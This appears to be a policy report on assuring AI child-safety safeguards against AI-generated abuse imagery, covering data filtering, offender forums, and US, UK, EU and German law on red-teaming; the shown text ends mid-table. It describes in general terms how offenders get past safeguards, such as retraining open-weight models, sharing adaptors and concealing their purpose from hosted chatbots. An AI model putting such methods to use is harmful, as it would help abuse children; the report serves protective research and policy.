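# Assurance of Child-Safety Safeguards in AI Systems and What Developers Disclose

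## What child-safety safeguards are meant to stop

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images, video or other depictions of the sexual abuse or exploitation of children. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made or altered with an AI system, whether it shows a real child or an invented one. Face-swapping software came first, but the larger change came in 2021 and 2022, when developers released image generators that anyone could download. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) traces the wide misuse of AI for making CSAM to those releases.

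A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from harming children or from helping someone else to harm them. Developers filter training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, block some of its outputs and watch for abusive accounts. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence others can examine, that a safeguard does what its developer claims. This is unusually hard to achieve for child safety because the obvious test, asking the system for illegal material, is a crime in many places.

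### Two different aims

One aim is to stop people from using AI to abuse children. Some offenders generate scenes with invented children. Others run an ordinary photograph of a real child through a "nudify" app, which makes the child appear naked, or turn existing abuse images of a known victim into new ones. *Generative AI (GAI)*, an overview by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), describes offenders who blackmail a child with a fabricated nude image after the child refuses to send a real one. Offenders also use AI to set up false social media accounts for grooming, which means winning a child's trust for sexual purposes. NCMEC knows of more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) identified in 2024 and 2025. In many of those cases, the offender was someone in the child's life.

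Some offenders are minors. In a survey that Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite, one in ten minors knew of peers who had used generative AI to make explicit images of other children.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that AI-generated sexual images can have victims even when the child shown is invented. The model may have learned from images of real abuse, and realistic fakes take up police time when officers are trying to find a real child. They also argue that such images may draw in people who would not otherwise have offended. That last claim is much harder to establish than the other two, and they present it as a possibility.

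The other aim is to protect children who use AI themselves. The worry is that a chatbot will enter into sexual conversation with a child, even one who is not trying to get round its safeguards. These safeguards have to keep working throughout a long, ordinary conversation, and they often depend on the provider knowing or guessing the user's age. Researchers have studied this problem less. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, mentions chatbots that held sexual conversations with children's accounts but confines its own analysis to images.

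### From training data to release

An image generator is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights, which developers set by training it on billions of captioned pictures. The most common kind, a diffusion model, learns to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, bringing the picture closer to the user's written request, or prompt, at each step. Developers train chatbots on text, first to predict the next word and then on examples of good and bad answers.

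People can fine-tune either kind of model, which means training the finished model further on new data to specialise it. A common shortcut is an adaptor (often a LoRA, for "low-rank adaptation"), a small, easily shared file of changes to the model's parameters. Most adaptors are harmless, such as those that teach a model a drawing style. But the same technique can specialise a model in abuse imagery or in the likeness of a particular child.

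Safeguards can begin with the training data. Developers can skip websites known to host CSAM and use hash matching, which compares each file's digital fingerprint with those of known CSAM. Hash matching finds only material that someone has already identified, so for new images developers need a classifier, a program that sorts inputs or outputs into categories such as allowed and prohibited. Developers can measure a classifier's performance by its recall, the share of harmful items it catches, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. Both matter because harmful items are rare. If 100 files in a million are illegal, a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would catch 95 of them, miss 5, and flag about 10,000 harmless files.

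Removing all CSAM from the training data might not be enough to stop a model from producing it. A model that has learned from harmless pictures of children and from adult pornography may be able to combine the two, so some guidance tells developers to remove the adult material as well. Kale and colleagues demonstrated this mechanism by training small models on pictures of blond people and pictures of people in eyeglasses, with no picture showing both. The models could still produce blond people in eyeglasses. This is a proxy test, in which researchers use a lawful, harmless stand-in for the illegal material and infer the result for the real thing, though how far that inference holds is a separate question.

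Some developers skip even basic cleaning of their training data. LAION-5B, a widely used collection of five billion captioned images, contained links to CSAM, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion were trained on data that included some illegal material.

Before release, developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and then red-team it, meaning testers deliberately try to make it fail so that the developer can fix the failures. When testing for CSAM, most testers have to use proxies. Britain has chosen to make a narrow exception for authorised testers, organisations legally permitted to test whether a model can produce CSAM. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* says the government will be able to authorise a small number of them under strict conditions.

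Once the model is in use, classifiers can check prompts and outputs. Providers can also point people who ask for illegal content towards help, take reports from users, and mark generated pictures with a watermark or a label showing their origin. Many developers publish a system card, also called a model card, which describes the model or product, its tests and its safeguards.

A developer may discover CSAM in a model's training data only after the model is finished. The sure remedy is to retrain the model without it, but this can be too expensive to be practical. Methods that try to erase the concept from the existing model are cheaper, but Kale and colleagues point out that they give only probabilistic guarantees and that hostile prompts can defeat them.

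### Hosted and open-weight models

How much of this protection lasts depends on how the developer releases the model. People can use a hosted model only through its provider's service, where the provider can filter content, monitor use and withdraw access. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, then run and alter them outside the developer's control.

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
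|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Stays in effect | Travels with the model, though further training can undo it |
| Trained refusals | Provider can repair and update them | Users can reverse them |
| Filters on prompts and outputs | Run on the provider's servers | Users can remove them |
| Account monitoring and suspension | Available | Not available once the user has the files |

Filtering the training data is therefore the most important safeguard for an open-weight model. Research cited by Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggests that well-filtered models resist tampering better, though determined users can still retrain them. For everything else in the table, the developer relies on the goodwill of whoever downloads the model.

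Kale and colleagues report that most AI-generated abuse material, and most models specialised to make it, derive from open models. Even excellent evidence about a hosted image generator would therefore not cover most of the problem. AISI similarly concludes that checks on a base model before release cannot fully prevent misuse, and that other measures are needed while the model is distributed and used. Hosted services still matter a great deal because they are easy to use and their providers can fix the problems that testers find.

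### Developers, platforms, hotlines and police

Developers build the models, and hosting platforms either run them for the public or offer models and adaptors for download. Many of the models on download platforms come from third parties who face no testing requirement. The platforms seldom assess a model before offering it, and mostly wait for someone to flag it before taking it down.

A hotline, such as NCMEC in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain, is a body authorised to receive and assess reports of CSAM. American companies must report suspected CSAM to NCMEC when they become aware of it. NCMEC's analysts label the files, pass reports to the police and turn confirmed material into hashes. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says that by the end of 2025 it was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies that had chosen to take part.

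Police forces investigate offenders and look for the children in the images. They also have legal powers that the others lack. According to Kale and colleagues, US developers have the technical skill but generally cannot legally hold CSAM, while hotlines can hold it but cannot test whether a model will generate it. US police can legally do both, but may have neither the money nor the expertise.

### How much of it there is

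The IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 in all of 2025. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender. Most of the children appeared to be between seven and 13, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

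These totals cover only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), so they are not comparable with the 8,029 realistic images and videos that the IWF counted for 2025 in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). The number of videos has grown even faster. The IWF found 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, and it put 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category, according to its release *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026).

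A hotline counts only what its analysts find and assess, so its count depends on where they look. AISI mentions an earlier IWF study that found 3,512 AI-generated images in one month on a single dark-web forum. The true number in circulation must be far higher than the half-year figure, but nobody knows by how much.

Children are also reporting more suspected fakes. Report Remove, a British service that helps children get explicit images of themselves taken offline, received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of these fakes may have been made with ordinary image editing.

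A much larger figure that circulated in November 2026 comes from Childlight's *2026 Into the Light Index on Global Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026), which puts the global rise in reports of AI-generated CSAM at 8,411% over two years. The underlying numbers are American, however. NCMEC received 4,700 reports with a link to generative AI in 2023 and about 400,000 in 2025, excluding 1.1 million from Amazon that concerned training data. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) stresses that these are tips, not victims or images, and company reporting habits can swell such counts. In 2025 NCMEC also received more than 182,000 reports of people possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated CSAM, a narrower count that is more useful for judging offenders' behaviour.

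### Four difficulties

In a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kale and colleagues consider whether child safety needs special methods or only more diligent use of ordinary ones. Failure to clean a training set is plain neglect, and no new science is needed to explain it. But they name four difficulties that diligence alone would not remove.

Almost nobody outside hotlines and police forces is allowed to hold CSAM, whereas most AI safety research assumes that researchers can collect examples of what they want to prevent. As a result, no standard collection exists for comparing detectors. The restriction also makes it harder to develop models that resist harmful fine-tuning, because many of the methods for doing so require training on the harmful material.

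Testers usually find out whether a model can do something by prompting it to do it, but deliberately generating CSAM is illegal in the United States, even for safety testing. Developers there report that they either test proxies or avoid such testing altogether. A developer that has run no tests can have little idea whether its safeguards work.

Offenders work together to get around safeguards, and almost no failure is tolerable because a single output can be illegal and can harm a particular child. Kale and colleagues treat it as an open question whether removing 99.9% of the CSAM from a training set would stop a model from learning to make it. Developers usually disclose only high-level descriptions of their safeguards. Outsiders need more detail to check developers' claims, but some of that detail would also help offenders.

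Exposure to CSAM can cause trauma, including post-traumatic stress disorder, in the people who build and test safeguards. Spending their days thinking like an offender to test a system is also a psychological strain. This limits any method that needs a lot of human labour, such as labelling images or writing hostile prompts by hand. Automation reduces the exposure but doesn't end it. At NCMEC, hash matching spares staff from seeing the same files again, but analysts review each image or video at least three times before its hash goes on the list for companies.

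## Start from how offenders share knowledge of weak safeguards

Safeguards are much harder to test when offenders work together, because one tester or team has to represent thousands of people who share what they learn. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from the dark web, which people reach through software that hides their identity and location. Several forums there exist for sharing CSAM, and some added sections on AI in 2023.

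### Who has watched the forums, and how

The IWF has studied one dark-web forum twice. For *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), its analysts identified all the AI-generated images that users posted there in September 2023. Twelve analysts then spent 87.5 hours assessing the images most likely to be illegal. For *What has changed in the AI CSAM landscape?* (2024), analysts returned the following spring and assessed everything they found.

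| | September 2023 | 9 March to 7 April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images posted, with duplicates | 20,254 | 13,906 |
| Images assessed | 11,108 | 12,148 |
| Images judged criminal under UK law | 2,978 | 3,512 |
| AI-generated videos posted | 0 | 9 |
| Threads with AI-generated content | 74 | 106 |
| Views of AI threads started in the period | 261,920 | 319,141 |

Users posted about a third fewer images the second time, but 18% more criminal ones. Views rose by 22%, though the IWF could not tell whether more people were looking or the same people were looking more often. It also warned in 2023 that the images came from a single forum, that its users preferred girls and less explicit images, and that a few regular posters had made large batches of them.

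In *Unveiling AI's Threats to Child Protection*, Kokolaki and Fragopoulou (2025) studied text from a database that continually copies posts from CSAM forums but collects no images. Both work at the Greek research institute behind the hotline SafeLine. They counted 1,325 posts about AI in 2022, 9,204 in 2023 and about 15,400 in 2024. The 2024 count covers 14 forums and the earlier counts cover ten each, so some of the rise from 2023 to 2024 may come from wider coverage.

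The researchers then closely read 170 posts from May to November 2024. Most were about specialised models, partly because the researchers chose posts by searching for terms such as "finetuning". The sample is therefore much more useful for learning what people discuss than how often they discuss it.

A policing research institute at Anglia Ruskin University has also read dark-web posts about AI. According to a summary of the university's *Artificial intelligence-produced child sexual abuse material*, offenders teach themselves from online guides and collaborate with others.

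The largest recent study, *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and Jadhav, 2026), concerns a related problem, fake sexual images of people who have not consented to them. It analysed 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 submissions on Reddit over 165 days in 2025. Users' technical ability varied widely, and experts shared their knowledge with newcomers. This supports the view that people learn from each other on forums, but it cannot show how many are learning to make CSAM.

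None of these studies gives a success rate. People who try something, fail and give up may never post about it, and boasts are hard to check. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes an offender who posted 16 images in January 2026 and claimed to have made them with a well-known hosted image tool. Three of the images were criminal under UK law, but the IWF could not verify which tool had produced them. The IWF also says its analysts have only a partial view, because people exchange models over encrypted networks and run them offline.

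A working model or guide on a forum proves to an evaluator that a method exists, even if the forum is untypical. It is weak evidence of how many people use the method or how often it works for them.

### What offenders teach each other

IWF analysts saw people new to AI ask for tutorials or step-by-step help, and more experienced users encouraged them to try. Kokolaki and Fragopoulou found users who turned to guides on the forums after searching the open web for instructions without success.

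Experienced users also learn from one another. They post results for criticism, ask how others trained their models, and offer to run the same data through different settings to see which works best. Their main reward is reputation. According to the IWF, one person who trains and shares models had received more than 3,000 thanks on a single forum. Users there rarely sell their work openly, so newcomers can get it for free. Selling is more common on the open web, where advertisements offer finished images and courses.

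A specialised model is often the most useful thing offenders can share because, unlike advice, it gives recipients the results of someone else's skill without requiring them to learn it. In 2023 the IWF found just over 100 posts on one forum that claimed to offer such models. In 2024 it found a page with links to models of 128 named victims of child sexual abuse. In December 2025 its analysts examined a forum with 202 models available, including some that reproduced the likenesses of known victims and child actors. These counts measure different things and do not form a trend, but they show that many models are available to newcomers.

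Users also tell each other what fails, dismissing some models as too heavily censored and reporting unsuccessful attempts on commercial AI pornography sites. These failures are only partly reassuring, because the IWF took action over criminal images linked to two of these sites in the year to March 2024.

A few users in the Greek study complained that general-purpose models could not depict children's bodies realistically enough for their purposes, and one predicted that no publicly released model ever would. They relied on adaptors instead. This is slight evidence that a gap in what a model can depict hinders offenders, and somewhat stronger evidence that they know how to fill it.

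IWF analysts found forum users discussing how they had used mainstream hosted chatbots for technical help with open image models, after hiding what the help was for. A chatbot can therefore assist in making CSAM without producing any sexual text, and a test that checks only for abusive text would miss this. Refusing every question about image software would be a poor remedy, since most people who ask have innocent reasons. A provider might do better to look at the rest of the conversation or the account's history.

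### Why open-weight models attract them

Open-weight models were already widely used to make CSAM when the IWF first reported on the problem in 2023, and the IWF has called them offenders' tool of choice in later reports. People on the forums know that providers can't see what users do with these models and that users can undo the safeguards. One user quoted by the IWF was confident that enough further training would override any safety training in a new model.

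When offenders choose an AI model, they care as much about avoiding arrest as about avoiding filters. On their forums, they warn each other that a company might record their activity on a hosted service and link it to them. Some forums ban users who try to make CSAM with hosted models, according to the IWF.

If forum users avoid a hosted model because they fear being traced, their silence about it is very weak evidence about its filters. Less cautious people may be misusing the same service elsewhere. The IWF notes several instances of people using the hosted tool in the January 2026 case to make sexualised images of adults and children, even though dark-web users appeared largely unwilling to use it. A provider should not treat a service's absence from the forums as a successful test of its safeguards.

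Open-weight models are not a separate problem either. The IWF cites an estimate that they are several months behind commercial services, with the gap narrowing. The current capabilities of hosted models therefore give some warning of what offenders will soon be able to do in private with open models.

### What sharing does to a test

Suppose 5,000 people look for a way round a safeguard, and each has a 0.1% chance of finding one independently of the others. Each person fails with probability 0.999, so all of them fail with probability 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%. The chance that somebody succeeds is

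1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%.

On average, five people would find the weakness. Once one of them posted it, the other 4,995 could use it too.

The numbers are invented, but they show how easily testing could mislead a developer. Twenty testers, each with the same 0.1% chance, would find nothing about 98% of the time. The developer would have to reduce each person's chance to about one in 500,000 to bring the whole group's chance of success below 1%.

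Real forum users do not search independently. If they all copy the same bad idea, 5,000 people may achieve little more than one person would, and the true figure could be far below 99.3%. The calculation also leaves out that users can try more than once and build on each other's partial successes, which could raise the figure.

Offenders also differ in skill, so their average chance of success is misleading. If ten experts each have a 50% chance of finding the weakness and the other 4,990 people have none, the average is still 0.1%, but the chance that at least one person succeeds is 99.9%. A developer who picked 20 of the 5,000 at random to test the safeguard would miss all ten experts about 96% of the time.

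Tests for deliberate abuse should therefore measure what a beginner could do with the best help in circulation, rather than what the average user could do. Testers need to start with the methods and models that offenders already share, as far as the law allows, and then try to improve on them as a skilled forum user would. The average user is still a sensible standard for some other questions, such as how often a chatbot behaves badly with a child who is not trying to provoke it.

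The damage from a shared weakness also depends on whether anyone can repair it. When thousands of people use the same trick on a hosted model, the provider may spot the pattern, and a single repair blocks the trick for everyone. Evaluators of hosted models should therefore measure how quickly the provider notices and fixes a new weakness, as well as how many weaknesses they can find before release. An open-weight developer can release a better version, but people who prefer the old one will keep it.

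### Why a fixed set of tests gets old

A developer that runs the same tests on every new model can compare the results and check that old weaknesses have not returned. But the tests become less useful as a measure of present danger, partly because developers learn from them. Kale and colleagues describe providers training classifiers on harmful prompts found by red teams. A classifier trained this way should do well on those prompts but may not recognise a new approach.

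Offenders also change what they do. In July 2024 the IWF described fully AI-generated abuse videos as rare and primitive, with jerky movement and faces that changed from frame to frame. By its 2026 report, realistic video was common. Tests built in early 2024 around still images would have missed this change.

Specialised models have also changed. Of the abuse models that users linked to directly on the forum in 2024, 35% were for a newer generation of image generator and the rest were for older ones. The IWF reports that some more recent generators can copy a child's likeness from a single picture without an adaptor. A developer whose tests assume that offenders need an adaptor to do this would underestimate what its own model can do without one.

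These examples show that offenders' methods change, so old tests will miss things. They do not show how fast a set of tests loses its value, so there is no good basis for saying that one will last six months or two years. Retesting on a fixed timetable is a reasonable minimum, but a developer should also retest when it learns of a new method, when people start combining its model with a new kind of tool, or when it changes the model. AISI says offenders adapt quickly, and is mapping how they make, exchange and use AI-generated CSAM to find the best points to intervene. Such a map could help testers decide where to look next.

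### How companies and hotlines share signals in return

The people trying to stop this also share what they know, and hotlines do so mainly through hashes. The IWF added 317,101 images and videos to its hash list in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* reports that new rules from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, extend hash matching to more sites, including pornography services.

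Since hash matching cannot recognise a newly generated picture, companies also need to share information about the people involved and how they operate.

The Tech Coalition, an industry association, has run Lantern, a programme for sharing child-safety signals between companies, since 2023. A company that finds an account breaking its child-safety rules can share details such as a username or email address with other members, and members can also share hashes and the coded words that offenders use. Each signal is only a lead, so the company that receives it has to investigate before acting against anyone. Lantern is useful against offenders who move between platforms, such as someone who meets a child in a game and continues on a messaging app. It is less useful against someone running an open-weight model at home, who may have no account for a company to report.

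Reports from the public can help connect the open web with the forums. Kokolaki and Fragopoulou searched forum sections about AI for the website domains in 148 confirmed reports of CSAM that SafeLine received between June and November 2024. Ninety of the reports led to three domains, all of which also appeared in posts on a single dark-web forum. Such a match can point investigators to a forum where people are exchanging models and to websites that deserve closer attention, but it does not prove that the reported files were AI-generated.

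A usable account of a weakness in its own model is the hardest thing for an AI developer to obtain. The IWF left details out of its public report so that it would not serve as a guide, and the Greek researchers removed model names from the posts they quoted. These were sensible decisions, but a developer can read every public study and still not know whether its own product is affected, so it needs a private source.

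One such source is membership of a hotline. Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, had become the IWF's first member from the AI sector by July 2024, and the IWF says it now works directly with model developers through membership. To turn a hotline's warning into a test, a developer would need to know which version of its model the warning concerns, roughly what method is involved, and when analysts first saw it. It would then have to reproduce the weakness without breaking the law.

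## Establish what testing the law permits

A developer that checks a reported weakness in its product by trying to make CSAM commits a crime in the United States and, for now, in Britain. In the European Union, whether this is legal depends on the member state. The owner of a computer can authorize security testers to break into it, but only the state can authorize a company's staff to make CSAM.

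### Why good motives do not protect an American tester

Federal law forbids people to generate CSAM intentionally. The intent requirement usually protects people who do so by accident, such as someone who asks an image generator for a family at the beach and gets an illegal picture. It may not protect a red-teamer who writes a prompt to find out whether a model will produce CSAM. The red-teamer is trying to make the model do so, even if the motive is good, and has probably kept a log of the attempt. Federal law also punishes attempts, so a tester could be at risk even if the model refuses every request.

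*How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that no federal protection exists for companies or researchers who want to run adversarial tests. Some states do protect them. Arkansas, for example, exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing CSAM, but a state exemption is no defence to a federal charge.

It is also unclear which tests carry legal risk. Testers can try borderline prompts, but one of these might still produce an illegal image. David Rust-Smith, a machine learning engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that his organisation would do more red teaming if it were less uncertain about which parts are legally risky. A small AI company is unlikely to understand the risk better than Thorn, which specialises in child safety.

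The rules on holding CSAM are nearly as strict. According to Kale and colleagues, besides matching hashes, a company may sometimes be able to extract embeddings from CSAM it has detected on its own platform. It can use these numerical summaries of images to train a detector. For closer access, the company needs a partnership with the police or a hotline. Hotlines can give outside developers of detection tools limited, secure access to CSAM.

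Thorn works through partners like this, which Rust-Smith says slows the work. When one of Thorn's models performs badly, the engineers have to wait for feedback from people authorised to store and review CSAM, instead of looking at the mistakes themselves as they normally would. But all these arrangements are for building detectors, and they do not let a company find out what an image generator can make.

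American companies must also preserve the CSAM they report to NCMEC. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the preservation period to one year, after Stanford researchers found that police struggled to pursue cases because companies did not keep records long enough. A company may therefore have illegal files that it must keep for investigators but generally cannot use to test or train its models. If a lawful test accidentally produced an illegal image, the company might have to report and preserve that too, so it should agree on a procedure with its lawyers before testing starts.

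In response, some developers test stand-ins and others avoid the subject. Their public commitments can sound more ambitious. In 2024, companies including Meta, Microsoft and Civitai, a platform for sharing image models, committed to Thorn's Safety by Design principles, which include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material, but did not explain how.

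Such a statement could mean that the experts checked whether a chatbot gives advice to abusers, tested with harmless substitutes for illegal images, or went as close to the legal limit as their lawyers would allow. Mithani suggests that companies may say little because they fear legal consequences. That is plausible, but without more detail, outsiders cannot tell a cautious company from one that has done almost nothing.

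### The case for a safe harbour

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, wants Congress to create a safe harbour that would let companies red-team their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution, as long as they kept to set conditions. She argues that the people doing this work have "one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders accept no such limits. Even a company that sincerely wants a safer model takes on legal risk by testing it for CSAM, which gives companies a reason not to test.

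The executive branch could act more quickly than Congress. The Department of Justice could publish a "comfort letter" protecting red teaming, much as it adopted a policy in 2022 against charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. The president could also issue an executive order. But a later administration could withdraw either one, as President Trump did with President Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office, and a company might then worry about tests it had already run. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but Pfefferkorn points out that this would not scale.

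One fear is that offenders would pose as safety workers to make CSAM with impunity. Pfefferkorn proposes protecting only people whom a particular company employs or has under contract. That should stop someone from claiming to be an independent researcher after police find images on his computer. But it would also exclude academics who test a model without its developer's agreement, and it does not suit open-weight models released by informal groups of volunteers.

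Pfefferkorn has also met the objection on Capitol Hill that a safe harbour would simply help "Big Tech" when it deserves punishment. But Congress could protect a company's tests and still leave it fully liable for the model it releases.

A better version of the objection is that strict conditions would favour large companies, which can afford secure facilities, specialist staff and lawyers. This is a real drawback of making the exemption narrow enough to keep impostors out. Pfefferkorn would include contractors, which would reduce the disadvantage to small developers because several of them could hire the same specialist tester. Small developers also gain little from the present law, because they are the least able to pay for advice on how much testing it permits.

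Congress does not appear to have passed a safe harbour for testing. Some of its recent bills deal with neighbouring problems:

- The Safe Cloud Storage Act would protect cloud companies that store CSAM for police and prosecutors under contract and meet certain security requirements. According to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025), it crossed to the House in May 2026.
- A bill from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim concerns CSAM in training data. It would protect companies that comply with new guidelines and act in good faith, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*.
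- The STOP CSAM Act would let victims sue companies that host CSAM on their websites. MLex's *US senators add online safety provisions to the defense authorization* (2026) describes an attempt in June to attach it to the annual defence bill.

The cloud storage bill is the most encouraging for Pfefferkorn's proposal, because it shows that senators will protect private companies that handle CSAM for a narrow purpose. None of the three bills, as summarised, would protect red teaming. If Congress passed only the STOP CSAM Act, some companies would have more reason to want safe models, but their right to test them would be no clearer.

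### Britain has a power to authorise testers

British testers are in a similar position. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a minister telling the House of Lords that testers could face prosecution if they created illegal images. The Crime and Policing Bill already contained a power to authorise tests of AI tools for making CSAM. In November 2025 the government replaced that power with a broader one that also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

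The broader power matters for chatbots, which can help an abuser without producing a picture. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (2025) mentions advice on grooming techniques as one of the additions. The offences for which testers could have a defence include possessing a manual on abusing children, so a tester could find out whether a chatbot will write one.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's page on the Act, and its testing provisions, sections 111 and 112, came into force on 29 June. They let the Secretary of State make regulations that would give a defence to authorised people who test whether a technology can create prohibited material, or whether someone made or adapted it for that purpose. Without those regulations, the sections do not give anyone a defence.

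By early December 2026, the government did not appear to have made any such regulations or designated any tester, so a British developer that asks its own model for CSAM is still in the position the minister described.

The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) says that those authorised could include AI developers and charities such as the IWF. Its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) adds that ministers could authorise officials in the Home Office or another department.

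Ministers could attach conditions to an authorisation, and could change, suspend or withdraw it. They could also charge fees to recover their costs. The regulations could make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The memorandum justifies the offence by citing the risk of an authorised tester substantially failing to follow the safety rules. Parliament would have to approve the regulations but would not vote on individual testers, because the government regards choosing them as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process".

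The detailed conditions for testing are the main thing to watch. The government promised that a group of experts would help design them to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and look after the researchers' welfare. The conditions will also determine how useful the tests are to anyone other than the tester. An authorised charity that finds a serious failure in a model might need permission to show the developer how it happened, and the developer might want to keep some of the evidence to check its repair. If the conditions forbade both, the test would do little to help fix the problem.

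Britain's approach deals with impostors better than Pfefferkorn's proposal does, since the government would vet each tester in advance. But few people could test, and a developer might have to wait for authorisation. Authorisation would also be a defence only to British offences, so an American company could not rely on it for prompts its staff wrote in California or images it stored there.

### Holding an offender's model

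The Act also creates an offence that will affect anyone who studies the specialised models offenders share. Section 72 will make it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning something made or adapted for creating CSAM. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Parallel sections cover Scotland and Northern Ireland. The published text of the Act still marks these sections as not in force.

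The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the offence targets people who optimise models to make CSAM and will not criminalise AI developers. That fits the offence's wording, since nobody makes or adapts an ordinary image generator to produce CSAM.

Someone who downloads a suspicious adaptor to examine it has less legal protection. Once section 72 takes effect, that person could commit an offence without generating any images. People who had no reason to suspect what they had are protected, but an investigator usually downloads a file because it looks suspicious. A careful researcher might be able to use the defence for acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but would have to prove it. That defence covers only the image-generator offence, so it would not excuse any CSAM the researcher then made with the model. Authorisation under section 111 could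 cover both offences.

Separately, a platform that hosts a user's model commits no offence under section 72 if it does not know what the model is and removes it promptly on finding out.

### Should testing be compulsory?

Sections 111 and 112 do not oblige developers to test their models or to ask for authorisation. Rani Govender, policy manager at the British children's charity NSPCC, told the BBC that testing "cannot be optional" and called for a mandatory duty on AI developers (*UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*).

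Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a Member of Parliament asked in January about the merits of mandatory testing. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, first cited the existing criminal law and the duty of online services to find and remove CSAM, then discussed the bill. He answered another parliamentary question on the subject the same way in February.

The NSPCC is right that a voluntary scheme tends to attract developers who already take the problem seriously. But requiring every developer to test its own models would make little sense while only a few organisations can do so lawfully. A more workable rule would require developers to have certain models tested by an authorised tester, and the government would have to authorise enough testers to meet the demand. Even this would do little about models that anonymous users specialise and share, because nobody would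 submit them for testing.

### European law leaves the answer to each country

In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act to ban AI systems intended to make CSAM and those without reasonable safeguards against making it. Recital 13 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says the ban should not prevent the use of an AI system where a "without right" defence applies under national law, and gives red teaming and evaluation as an example, alongside the work of police and prosecutors. This addresses the risk that a strict reading of the ban could stop people from testing whether a system complies.

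The phrase "without right" comes from the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, which requires member states to punish various acts involving CSAM when someone commits them without right. The requirement doesn't cover people with a legal justification, but each country largely decides what counts as one. The recital is the clearest recognition in EU law that red teaming can be legitimate. It does not oblige a country to accept red teaming as a defence, since recitals explain a law's purpose and do not create rights. Recital 15 adds that people may still face prosecution under other laws for conduct that the ban covers.

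For a company with offices in several member states, the same test could therefore be lawful in one and criminal in another. The purpose of the test also matters, because Recital 13 refers to tests of whether a system complies with the ban. That description fits a developer checking its own image generator well, but it doesn't cover a researcher who wants to generate CSAM to train a better detector, even if the detector would help children.

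### Criminal liability in Germany

Germany shows how much can depend on national law. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026), two public prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office, two legal scholars and two computer scientists consider who could be criminally liable when someone makes CSAM with an AI model. They use hypothetical cases in which a user does this deliberately, and vary details such as how the developer released the model, what it was for and whether it had up-to-date content moderation.

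They conclude that the user is generally the main offender, but that the person responsible for the model may also be liable for assisting. This person could be an independent developer, a researcher or a company's legal representative. The company itself cannot be liable, because German criminal law applies only to individuals. Ordinary employees are generally not liable for their company's model.

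Liability for assisting a crime requires intent, but conditional intent is enough, which roughly means that the person foresaw that a crime might happen and accepted it. Carelessness alone does not meet that standard. To judge what a developer accepted, a court might look at the developer's expertise, the quality of the content moderation, and any features that make the generated images easier to share.

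The prosecutors' involvement gives this analysis some weight, but it interprets statutes by applying them to hypothetical cases, and it concerns providers more than testers. A tester who deliberately makes a model produce CSAM seems to be in a similar legal position to the user in these cases, unless German law recognises a justification. The same seems to apply to an employee, since the employee would be making the image.

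The other consequence is that a test can strengthen the case against a developer. If it shows that a model will produce CSAM and the developer releases the model unchanged, the developer will find it much harder to deny having accepted the risk. Good moderation counts in a developer's favour, which is a reason to check that it works, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against testing. A law that protected testers would not remove the incentive to avoid testing unless it also put developers who failed to test at a disadvantage. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues expect that the AI Act's standards may come to influence how German courts assess criminal liability, which could help.

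### What each actor may do

The American entries below follow Kale and colleagues. The British entry describes what an authorisation could allow once regulations exist.

| Actor | Hold CSAM | Train a model on it | Generate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public | No | No | No |
| US AI developer | No, with narrow exceptions | No, with narrow exceptions | No |
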